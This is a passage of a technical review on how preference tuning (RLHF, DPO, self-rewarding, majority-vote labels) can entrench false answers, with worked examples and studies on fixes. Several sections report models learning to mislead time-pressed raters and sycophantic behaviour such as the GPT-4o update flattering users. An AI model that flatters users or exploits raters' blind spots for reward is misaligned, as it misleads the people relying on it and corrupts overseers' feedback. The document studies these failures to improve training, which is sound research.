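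The experiment has a serious flaw, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. This made it like a rater with $a = 0$, so the language model could improve its score only by sounding more convincing. The original team told them that the missing text was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen whole stories either, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

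Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena, but restored the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. They did not repeat the human tests or retrain on the other two rewards, although they found that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

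The results from Wen and colleagues are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers and that a model can learn to exploit this. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has that effect, because developers normally give the model the text it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real and note that the problem has already appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

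### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in late April 2025. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

In the account it published in early May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each seemed beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that this had probably made the problem worse.

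OpenAI's checks before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update.

Thumbs-up ratings aren't preference pairs, because each one rates a single answer, but they share the weakness in the rater's score. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and a sycophantic answer endorses their own opinion. They may not notice the sycophancy, either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

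### Instructions for AI judges

Replacing people with an AI judge does not remove the problem, because the judge's instructions can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues narrowed a list of about 3,600 values that people might ask a judge to consider to 200 that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, they gave a model 20 scenarios, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate answer, and asked which answer a judge who strongly prioritized that value would prefer. The model picked the sycophantic answer in 18 of the 20 scenarios for each of empathy, supportiveness and courtesy, and in 11 for safety.

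These instructions also had some effect in training. The researchers trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasized or played down a value. For values picked because they seemed to favor sycophancy, emphasizing the value rather than playing it down increased unwarranted agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. A developer who asks a judge to reward empathy may therefore get somewhat more sycophancy, but the effect depends mostly on which values the developer chooses and how much weight they get.

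### Experts, time and sources

Human labels can still track the truth. Anything that helps raters recognize a correct answer raises $q$ in the rater's score, and such help worked in some of the same studies.

Time seems to matter a great deal. In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers. Raters with three minutes per question misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers the models gave before RLHF; guessing would have led to a 50% error rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the untimed readers also had the advantage of deciding as a group.

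Instructions can direct attention to errors. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from two groups of people, one of which had first checked the answers for specific errors. For almost every type of error, that group's scores were more closely related to the errors. Reward models may also respond to instructions. When Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the Claude 2 reward model became better at picking out truthful replies.

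Experts should recognize more errors than crowdworkers, but their labels don't settle every comparison. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two groups on MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 response pairs. The two experts disagreed on about half of the pairs, so Jha focused on the 2,885 where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these, counting ties, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. These are probably the easier pairs, so the groups may differ more often on the rest.

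The two groups' labels still produce the same ranking of the six models that wrote the answers. Many of the differences cancel out in a model's average win rate. Averaging doesn't help a developer who needs the right label on a particular pair, such as the one about Australia's capital. Jha also measured only how often the groups disagreed, not how often the experts were right.

Jha had three open models judge a sample of the same pairs twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. When a model preferred the same answer both times, it agreed with the crowd's label more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Reversing the order had a larger effect, making the models switch their preference on 24% to 45% of the pairs.

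## How training entrenches a preferred error

Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons. But when raters consistently favor the same kind of wrong answer, their mistakes look exactly like preferences in the data, and training can make a model almost always give a false answer that only a slight majority preferred.

### Random mistakes

Suppose careful raters would prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, and a slip reverses each recorded choice with probability $e$. The share of recorded comparisons that the answer wins is then

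$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If the better answer wins a share $p$ of comparisons when labels are accurate, and random labeling mistakes flip a fraction $e$ of them, its share becomes $p'$, where $p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. For any $e$ below one half, the mistakes shrink its lead over an even split without reversing it. For example, if $p = 0.8$ and a quarter of the labels flip, the better answer still wins 65% of the time. A developer then needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons to be as sure of the order as with accurate labels, which is 4 times as many at a flip rate of 0.25 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

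Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a similar result for the early steps of DPO and related methods. In their simplified model, prompts form two clusters with opposite preferred answers. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model orders nearly all new pairs correctly at any flip rate up to a limit just below one half. The gap between that limit and one half shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N / N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, so increasing $N$ from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the gap about eight times smaller. Overlapping clusters require much more data. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the labels carry no information, and the model gets half of the new pairs wrong on average.

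Real preference data can be noisy enough for this to matter. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in hh-rlhf are noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from their noiseless versions. Results followed the same trend across model sizes as with clean labels, but slightly less closely.

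### Consistent mistakes

When raters share a mistake, collecting more data makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In the earlier example, a confident "Sydney" beat a hedged "Canberra" in 64% of comparisons when only 30% of raters knew Australia's capital. A majority vote of 11 such raters picks Sydney 83% of the time, and a vote of 101 picks it 99.8% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if working conditions push many raters' choices in the same direction on the same kind of prompt, a reward model will probably learn the shift, and that enlarging the dataset does not reliably prevent this. The argument rests on theory and on evidence from other kinds of supervised learning.

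Real preference data often mix prompts where a minority of labels are wrong with prompts where most are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones. An average flip rate can therefore be misleading. If 20% of labels flip on nine tenths of the prompts and 70% flip on the rest, the average is only 25%, but the data reverse the true order on a tenth of the prompts.

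Some methods try to find flipped labels, but it is hard to tell from a single label whether it was flipped, because raters sometimes prefer the worse answer even when the label has not been flipped. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the error rate of the best possible guess. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common and the better answer's true lead is $d$ points, that guess is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{d})$, which is 27% for a lead of one point and 5% for a lead of three.

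Their method, RW-DPO, pools evidence across comparisons instead. It first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then reduces the weight of labels that the model strongly contradicts. A label with weight 1 counts fully, one with weight 0.5 has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as the opposite preference. The model then trains again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats. When the researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose.

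This method works only if the first round of training teaches the model to prefer correct answers. On the Australia question, a model trained on the raters' choices would prefer Sydney. It would then disagree with the 36% of labels that favor Canberra, so the method could discard or reverse those correct labels.

### From a slight preference to near certainty

A false answer doesn't need a large majority to take over. Suppose the reference model favors a true answer over a false one by 3 to 1, and the reward model scores the false answer 0.3 points higher. Raters with those scores would choose the false answer only 57% of the time. At the optimum, the odds of the true answer against the false one are

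$$3 \times e^{-0.3/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | True answer's share of their joint probability |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 75% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% |

The false answer overtakes the true one once the reward gap exceeds $\beta \ln 3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.11 is enough, which corresponds to raters choosing the false answer just 53% of the time. The tuned model's probabilities therefore don't reflect how divided the raters were. (These figures describe the optimum, and DPO often stops well before it flips a ranking.)

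Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this reasoning to prompts in which the user states a false belief. Many different answers may endorse the belief, and many may correct it. If the model endorsed it with probability $q$ before tuning, the optimum changes that probability by

$$\frac{q\,(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the model's endorsing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

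The factor $q(1-q)$ limits how much training raises the probability of an error, but only if that probability starts very low. With a reward gap of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, an error that starts at 0.01% reaches only 0.2%, while one that starts at 1% reaches 17%.

When tuning is weak, the comparison between $m_1$ and $m_0$ depends on average rewards, and sycophancy rises if endorsing answers score higher on average. Stronger tuning gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, scores 2. Endorsing answers score lower on average, and tuning with $\beta = 1$ reduces their share from 50% to 38%. With $\beta = 0.1$, their share rises to more than 99.9%, because the model learns to give the persuasive answer almost every time.

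Shapira and colleagues then trace the average reward gap back to the raters. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it, can create the gap. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, its sign is that of

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{endorsing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}\right]$$

averaged over mixed pairs. A frequent slight preference for agreement isn't always enough to make $B$ positive. If the endorsing answer wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in the others, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about −0.1. A few errors that raters firmly reject can therefore outweigh many that they mildly like.

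To see how common positive gaps are, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap.

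This confirms that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change when a reward model selects among answers. It is less direct evidence about training, which the theory assumes has unlimited data and reaches the optimum exactly. The researchers did find that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its fine-tuned predecessor, but they compared the two models on all the prompts together. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase, but they did not test it, and applying it requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief.

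### Confident errors

Training can also make a model more certain of a wrong answer it already gives. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They took the probability of each token in an answer and calculated the geometric mean, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\bar{p} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

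Their "Gate B" contains the wrong answers for which $\bar{p}$ is at least 0.95. Correct answers above the same threshold fall into "Gate A". The threshold applies to the average probability per token, so a three-token answer can pass with a total probability of 0.86.

The researchers followed Tülu 3, the open 8B model, through its stages of training. The last column is calculated from their figures.

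| Stage | Confident and wrong (Gate B) | Confident and right (Gate A) | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 (0.28%) | 6.49% | 4.2% |
| SFT | 258 (1.16%) | 13.25% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 621 (2.79%) | 21.29% | 11.6% |
| Verifiable rewards | 852 (3.83%) | 24.62% | 13.5% |

Confident correct answers also became far more common, so part of the increase in confident errors comes from the model being more confident overall. But confident errors increased faster, and a confident answer from the final model was about three times as likely to be wrong as one from the pretrained model.

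Preference tuning added the most confident errors, 363, but SFT had already added 195 and training with verifiable rewards added another 231, so preferences are not the only cause. Rewarding correct answers can also make a model more certain in general, including on questions whose answers were not checked during training.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident wrong answers to changes in the models' parameters, but their comparison of pretrained and chat versions suggests that the prompt matters more than they claim. The chat version of Llama 3 8B gave 637 confident wrong answers with the chat format and 108 without it, while the pretrained version gave 18. Removing the format therefore eliminated about 85% of the increase for that model. It eliminated two thirds for Qwen3 8B and half for Mistral 7B. Some of their other figures conflict. By one count, tuning lowered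 Mistral 7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but another table implies that it rose from about 36% to 48%.

A further experiment better isolates the effect of DPO. The researchers trained an already tuned Mistral model on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten passes. One pass, a normal amount of training, barely changed the number of confident errors, which went from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes the model had 2,409, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. The researchers also tried capping the margin between the two answers' implied scores, so that a pair stopped affecting the model once it reached the cap. With the cap, the model had 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

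### Calibration under different training methods

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared confidence with accuracy across the full range of confidence levels, rather than only counting confident errors. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. For multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For other tasks, it was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

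Besides calibration error, they reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

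SFT did best by a wide margin. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the example answers to a question are "yes", the best probability for "yes" is 0.7. Reward-based training has no such target, and can push the probability of a slightly favored answer towards 1.

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but their results are more mixed. Calibration error fell under both methods, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, which could account for nearly all of GRPO's improvement. DPO's calibration error fell by 4.6 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 3.1, so higher accuracy probably explains only part of that drop.

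The comparison also puts DPO at a disadvantage, because the rejected answer on the math and trivia questions was an empty string. Those pairs taught the model nothing about telling right answers from wrong ones. DPO's AUROC fell most on the math questions, from 0.773 to 0.629.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yao and colleagues, who found that training on wrong-over-wrong pairs usually improved calibration. Yao's team and Xie's team both started with overconfident models, which became more accurate. The pretrained models in *The Alignment Paradox* were well calibrated, with an error of only 0.018 for Llama 3.1 8B, so their calibration had much more room to worsen. A model's average calibration can also improve while its few most confident answers become less reliable. The evidence therefore shows that long training on the same pairs can harm calibration, but not that preference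 tuning always does.

### Errors that supply the next round of data

Many developers tune a model in rounds, with the current model writing new answers for each round. Small errors can accumulate over the rounds, particularly if the current model also replaces the reference model, as *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns. The penalty then no longer pulls the model back towards its original answers.

The true answer in the earlier example starts with a 3 to 1 lead and has a reward 0.3 points too low. With $\beta = 1$, one round only lowers its share from 75% to 69%. If each round starts from the previous round's optimum and repeats the same reward error, the share falls to 47% after four rounds and 13% after ten. Ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 0.1$.

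The risk increases when the model also judges its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes an extreme version in which an answer's reward is simply its log-probability under the current model. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The Australia model then changes as follows:

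| Round | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |

If Canberra had started with the 50%, the same process would have raised it to 98%. This kind of self-rewarding helps when the model's most likely answer is right and does harm when that answer is wrong, because no information from outside the model distinguishes the two cases.

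*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept from economics to explain why such errors can be stable. It models a learner that can represent only a limited set of explanations of the world, none of them correct. The learner's behavior produces data, and it adopts the explanation that best fits those data, then does what seems best under that explanation. If that is what it was already doing, the learner is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. For example, a learner that can't distinguish approval from accuracy may say "Sydney", receive approval, and conclude that "Sydney" is accurate. It is acting rationally given what it can represent, and more of the same feedback won't correct it. The theory also allows behavior that cycles without settling.

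This is a model of an idealized learner that updates its beliefs and then chooses the best action, which isn't how gradient descent works. The researchers tested their predictions on the behavior of six existing model families, so the experiments don't show that preference tuning proceeds the same way.

### Voting on the answer

A common way to label data without outside help is to sample many answers to a question and treat the most frequent one as correct. Developers use these labels to build preference pairs or to reward matching answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The first is that a small sample may miss the model's most likely answer by chance, which larger samples correct. The second is that the most likely answer may be wrong, in which case larger samples only select it more reliably.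 Collecting more pairs need not remove the second error.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Rewarding a wrong answer makes the model give it more often, which increases its lead in the next vote, until the model may hardly give any other answer. The paper proposes giving more weight to answers that pass a check with an outside tool.

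Such training can still work surprisingly well, for a reason that *TRUER* (2026) calls "lucky hit". Suppose a model's answers to a hard math problem are scattered, with 10% giving the most common wrong number, 5% giving the right one and 85% giving other wrong numbers. If the vote selects the most common wrong number, the right answer goes unrewarded, but the 85% correctly receive no reward, so most of the rewards are accurate. The effect is weaker for the Australia model, where a vote for Sydney also leaves the right answer unrewarded and assigns the wrong reward to 70% of answers.

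The training algorithm can make a majority vote more harmful when few answers agree. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, each rewarded answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This advantage is 1 when half the answers are rewarded and 3 when only a tenth are. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding an answer only when the vote is concentrated and the leading answer is well ahead. This would protect the Australia model at the start, but not after three rounds of self-rewarding, when 98% of its answers are "Sydney".

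Checking answers with an imperfect program can create similar errors, according to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and the program wrongly accepts 2% of its solutions. The chance that a wrong solution passes and becomes the chosen answer is 8% with 4 attempts and 73% with 64. Sampling more answers therefore adds hard problems to the training data, but also more false solutions.

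Other researchers look for disagreement within the model. *CREAM* (2024) warns that treating a model's own labels as certain can produce overconfident mistakes, and gives less weight to pairs that different reward models rank inconsistently. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares the preferences a model expresses as a judge with the scores implied by its DPO training. The two often conflicted. Training them to agree, while keeping only the pairs on which they agreed, improved the model's results.

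These filters remove labels on which the model is inconsistent, so they can correct errors that come from uncertainty, but they can't detect an error that all of the model's judgments share. *TRUER* notes that a separate verifier has the same weakness if its training examples come from the model's majority answers. A verifier trained on the Australia model's votes would learn to accept "Sydney".

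## Ways to put correctness into the signal

A different loss can limit the harm from a pair like Sydney and Melbourne, but it cannot supply the missing answer. A developer still needs a person, a document or a test to tell true answers from false ones.

### Changing only the loss

During DPO, likelihood displacement can lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) traces this to a missing part of the loss. The paper splits the DPO loss into a term that uses the preference labels and a term that holds the model near the reference model. The second term needs no labels, so it could cover every possible answer, but standard DPO computes it only for the two answers in each pair. The paper's method, PRO, approximately restores the missing part by treating all unlabeled answers as a single answer.

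They prove that, with the full second term, the optimum multiplies the reference probability of every unlabeled answer by the same constant $C$. The preferred answer's factor is larger than $C$, and the rejected answer's is smaller. Suppose training on the Australia pair ends with a factor of $2C$ for Sydney and $C/2$ for Melbourne. Sydney's probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.74, Melbourne's falls from 0.3 to 0.11, and that of Canberra, the unlabeled answer, falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

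PRO can therefore stop the probabilities of both labeled answers from collapsing together, but it cannot favor a true answer that is absent from the pair. If the model had also given Perth some probability, that probability would have fallen by the same proportion as Canberra's.

### Ties and rejected pairs

Raters can say more about a pair of answers if the form offers more options. The labeling guide in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has one label, "Tie", for two good answers and another, "Both Fail", for two answers with serious faults such as invented citations or statistics. An informed rater would mark the pair Sydney and Melbourne as "Both Fail".

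Training methods do not always keep that distinction. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model to three outcomes. If the first answer's score leads by $\mu$, then

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(\mu - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{2\alpha} - 1}{(1 + e^{\mu+\alpha})(1 + e^{-\mu+\alpha})}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how large a lead has to be to count. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value they used, two answers with equal scores tie 24% of the time and each wins 38% of the time. A lead of two points cuts the chance of a tie to 11%.

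Training on a tie pulls the two answers' implied scores together until they are equal. These scores measure change since the start of training, so Sydney's and Melbourne's are already equal and the tie has no immediate effect. The model still says Sydney half the time, but Canberra keeps the probability it would have lost if the rater had been forced to choose Sydney.

The researchers built their ties from UltraFeedback answers with equal quality scores, so two excellent answers and two equally poor ones both count as ties. In one tied pair, both answers correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, yet a widely used version of the dataset marks one of them as preferred.

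They then trained Mistral 7B and checked how often it picked the preferred answer in new pairs without ties. On UltraFeedback, when ties made up 20% of the training data, DPO's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.0% and TODO's from 77.2% to 76.4%. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 17% ties, DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%, but TODO's rose from 76.8% to 78.5%. Ties had little effect on the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which was 60.3% before preference tuning and between 59.4% and 60.5% after training with TODO. Moya and colleagues showed that ties can also weaken a model's reliance on irrelevant features, but this does not teach it which answer is true either.

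Projects that collect "both bad" labels often use them only as a filter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five annotators judge each sample and removed any sample that at least one of them marked "Neither response is valid". Under that rule, the Australia pair would be removed, so it would not harm the model but would not teach it anything either. The rule may also remove many of the hardest questions for current models, where a correct answer would help most.

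Giving raters a "cannot judge" option would make the remaining comparisons more accurate. In the earlier example, only 30% of raters knew Australia's capital, and a confident "Sydney" beat a hedged "Canberra" 64% of the time. If the other 70% had declined to judge, Sydney would have won 20% of the remaining comparisons. The developer would have paid for many unused labels, though, and the option only works for raters who realize they don't know, since a rater who is sure the capital is Sydney will still vote for it.

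### Labels for single answers

In their paper on PRO, Guo and colleagues describe Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) as training on individual answers that raters mark as desired or undesired. Unlike comparisons, these labels have a zero point, so a rater can mark both Sydney and Melbourne as undesired. Judging one answer also takes less effort than comparing two.

Lowering the probability of both wrong cities makes Canberra more likely, as it did in the three-city model, but it also raises the probability of Perth or any other city the model might give as an answer. Negative labels rule out wrong answers without identifying the right one, so they help much more when there are three candidates than when there are 40 possible years for the opening of the Suez Canal.

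With some losses, the model would learn nothing from the two labels. When PRO trains on single-answer labels, it subtracts a prompt's average label from each of that prompt's labels. If both cities are marked as bad, both scores are zero and the model does not change. Adding a third answer marked as good would make the scores nonzero, so the model could learn from them.

KTO did worse than DPO in the TODO experiments. On UltraFeedback without ties, it picked the preferred answer in 73.8% of new pairs, against 76.4% for DPO. But both datasets consist of answers that someone had ranked or scored against each other, so the results are weak evidence about KTO's advantage when both answers in a pair are wrong.

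### Pairs ranked by factual checks

A developer can keep using preference pairs but change how the winner of each pair is chosen. FactTune (2023) and FLAME (2024) were early methods that built pairs from automated checks of factual accuracy. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested whether unreliable checks are good enough for this purpose.

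A model wrote two similar summaries of each document. One metric measured how close a summary's meaning was to the document's, and another estimated whether the document implied the summary. The researchers kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both metrics, which excluded 27% to 37% of the pairs, and trained with DPO on the remaining pairs. The table shows AlignScore results for summaries of Reddit posts. AlignScore is a separate automatic measure of how well a document supports a summary.

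| Model | Before preference tuning | After RLHF on general human preferences | After DPO on factual metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Tuning on general human preferences made all three models less faithful to their sources, while tuning on the factual metrics made them more faithful. Some of the gain may be specific to such metrics, since AlignScore works similarly to one of the two training metrics. When ChatGPT judged overall quality, it preferred the new summaries to the RLHF ones only 39% to 43% of the time, mainly because the new ones left out details, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

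Requiring the metrics to agree raised BART's best score on summaries of news articles from 79.9 to 86.6, but it lowered GPT-J's best score on summaries of Reddit posts from 95.6 to 93.8.

The method would not reliably exclude the Australia pair. Suppose a document names Canberra as the capital, and the two summaries say Sydney and Melbourne. Each metric still scores one summary higher, and if the metrics agree on which one, the pair goes into training. A minimum score for the chosen summary would prevent this. The metrics also check summaries only against the document, so if the document wrongly names Sydney, a summary that repeats the mistake counts as correct.

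A fixed order of criteria can let errors through in a similar way. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a rule for comparing responses to questions about legal texts. If the supplied text contains the answer, the rule checks whether each response attempts an answer, then whether that answer is supported by the text, correct, and complete, in that order. The first difference decides the winner. If the text does not contain the answer, a response that abstains beats one that tries. Discarding ties left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Two responses that are equally unsupported and incorrect could still form a pair if one is more complete.

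A developer with an answer key can require the chosen answer to be correct. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) did this using questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but incorrectly with a misleading one. Each pair had a correct response as the chosen answer and the misled response as the rejected one. The researchers used each pair with four versions of the prompt: one with a misleading hint, one with no hint, one with a correct hint and one with irrelevant text.

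The DPO loss was unchanged, so the information about truth came entirely from the choice of pairs. The share of correct answers that a misleading hint turned into wrong ones fell from 35.0% to 16.3% in Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 20.6% in Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on the other three kinds of prompt did not drop. The variety of prompts mattered, because a Llama model trained only on misleading hints became much worse at using correct ones.

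An answer key would exclude the Sydney and Melbourne pair, since neither city could be the chosen answer. But the developer has to obtain the key and then find or generate a correct response to put in the pair.

### Repairing the training examples

Someone who knows the capital can also write "Canberra" as a training example. This supplies the fact itself, but people make mistakes when they write answers to hard questions. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked whether comparisons are more useful for correcting these flawed examples than for DPO.

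Their method starts with a set of imperfect SFT examples. The researchers split it in half, train a model on each half, and have each model answer the prompts in the other half, so that it cannot repeat examples it was trained on. An annotator compares each existing example with the new answer. If the new answer wins, it can replace the old one. In most of the experiments, the researchers replace at most 15% of the examples per round. They then train a fresh model on the revised set and repeat the process.

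The experiments simulated unreliable supervision by having small models write the examples and make the comparisons for larger models. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. DPO added little or nothing to SFT in the four settings tested and sometimes lowered performance, while refining the examples helped in all four.

The researchers attribute DPO's failure to the strength of its penalty, $\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the model learned the annotator's mistakes. With a large one, it stayed too close to the SFT model, which had already learned the mistakes in the examples. Training a fresh model each round avoids this dilemma. DPO also worked when the comparisons were always right.

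They also tried the method with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. One person explained a "random forest" as a forest that does not appear on maps, and another replaced this with a model's correct explanation of the machine-learning method. Refinement kept improving the model over two rounds, while DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly and then leveled off. The results resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the time limit may not have made comparing answers very difficult.

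This kind of repair still depends on the annotator recognizing the correct answer. Suppose that only the existing example is correct for 100 prompts, and only the new answer is correct for another 100. An annotator who picks the correct answer 70% of the time repairs 70 examples and spoils 30. One who shares a popular misconception and is right only 40% of the time repairs 40 and spoils 60. The method also can't correct an example when both answers are wrong, as when the existing example gives Melbourne as Australia's capital and the model proposes Sydney.

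### Rewards for answers that can be checked

A verifiable reward gives 1 to Canberra and 0 to both Sydney and Melbourne. With GRPO, a pair of the two wrong answers provides no training signal because their rewards are equal, so it does not favor Sydney over Melbourne.

As with sampled preference pairs, training can reward the right answer only if it appears among the samples. Five samples from the Australia model include Canberra at least once 67% of the time. When correct answers appear, the method can work well, as it did in the recall experiments.

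The main restriction is that somebody must have an answer key or a test. *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that rules can check mathematics, logic puzzles and competitive programming, but not whether a story is engaging. Many factual questions fall in between. A program can compare a city's name with a key, but a long biography contains many claims, and a key is unlikely to cover them all.

A reward of 1 or 0 also encourages guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) notes that a wrong answer earns no less than "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. This may be one reason confident errors kept increasing during the verifiable-reward stage of Tülu 3.

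### Scoring "I don't know"

A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $k$, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - k\,(1-p)$$

from answering. This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, answering has a positive expected score if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With $k = 3$, the threshold is 75%, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6.

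The Australia model is right 20% of the time, so its answers average −0.6 with $k = 1$ and −2.2 with $k = 3$. "I don't know" scores better than both Sydney and Melbourne, so training can favor it even when the correct answer is missing. Canberra would still score best, but if most of the model's attempts are penalized, it may learn to abstain before it learns to choose Canberra.

Mohamadi and colleagues call training with this score reinforced hesitation. They first tried just telling 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, about the penalty. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points and answering was worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

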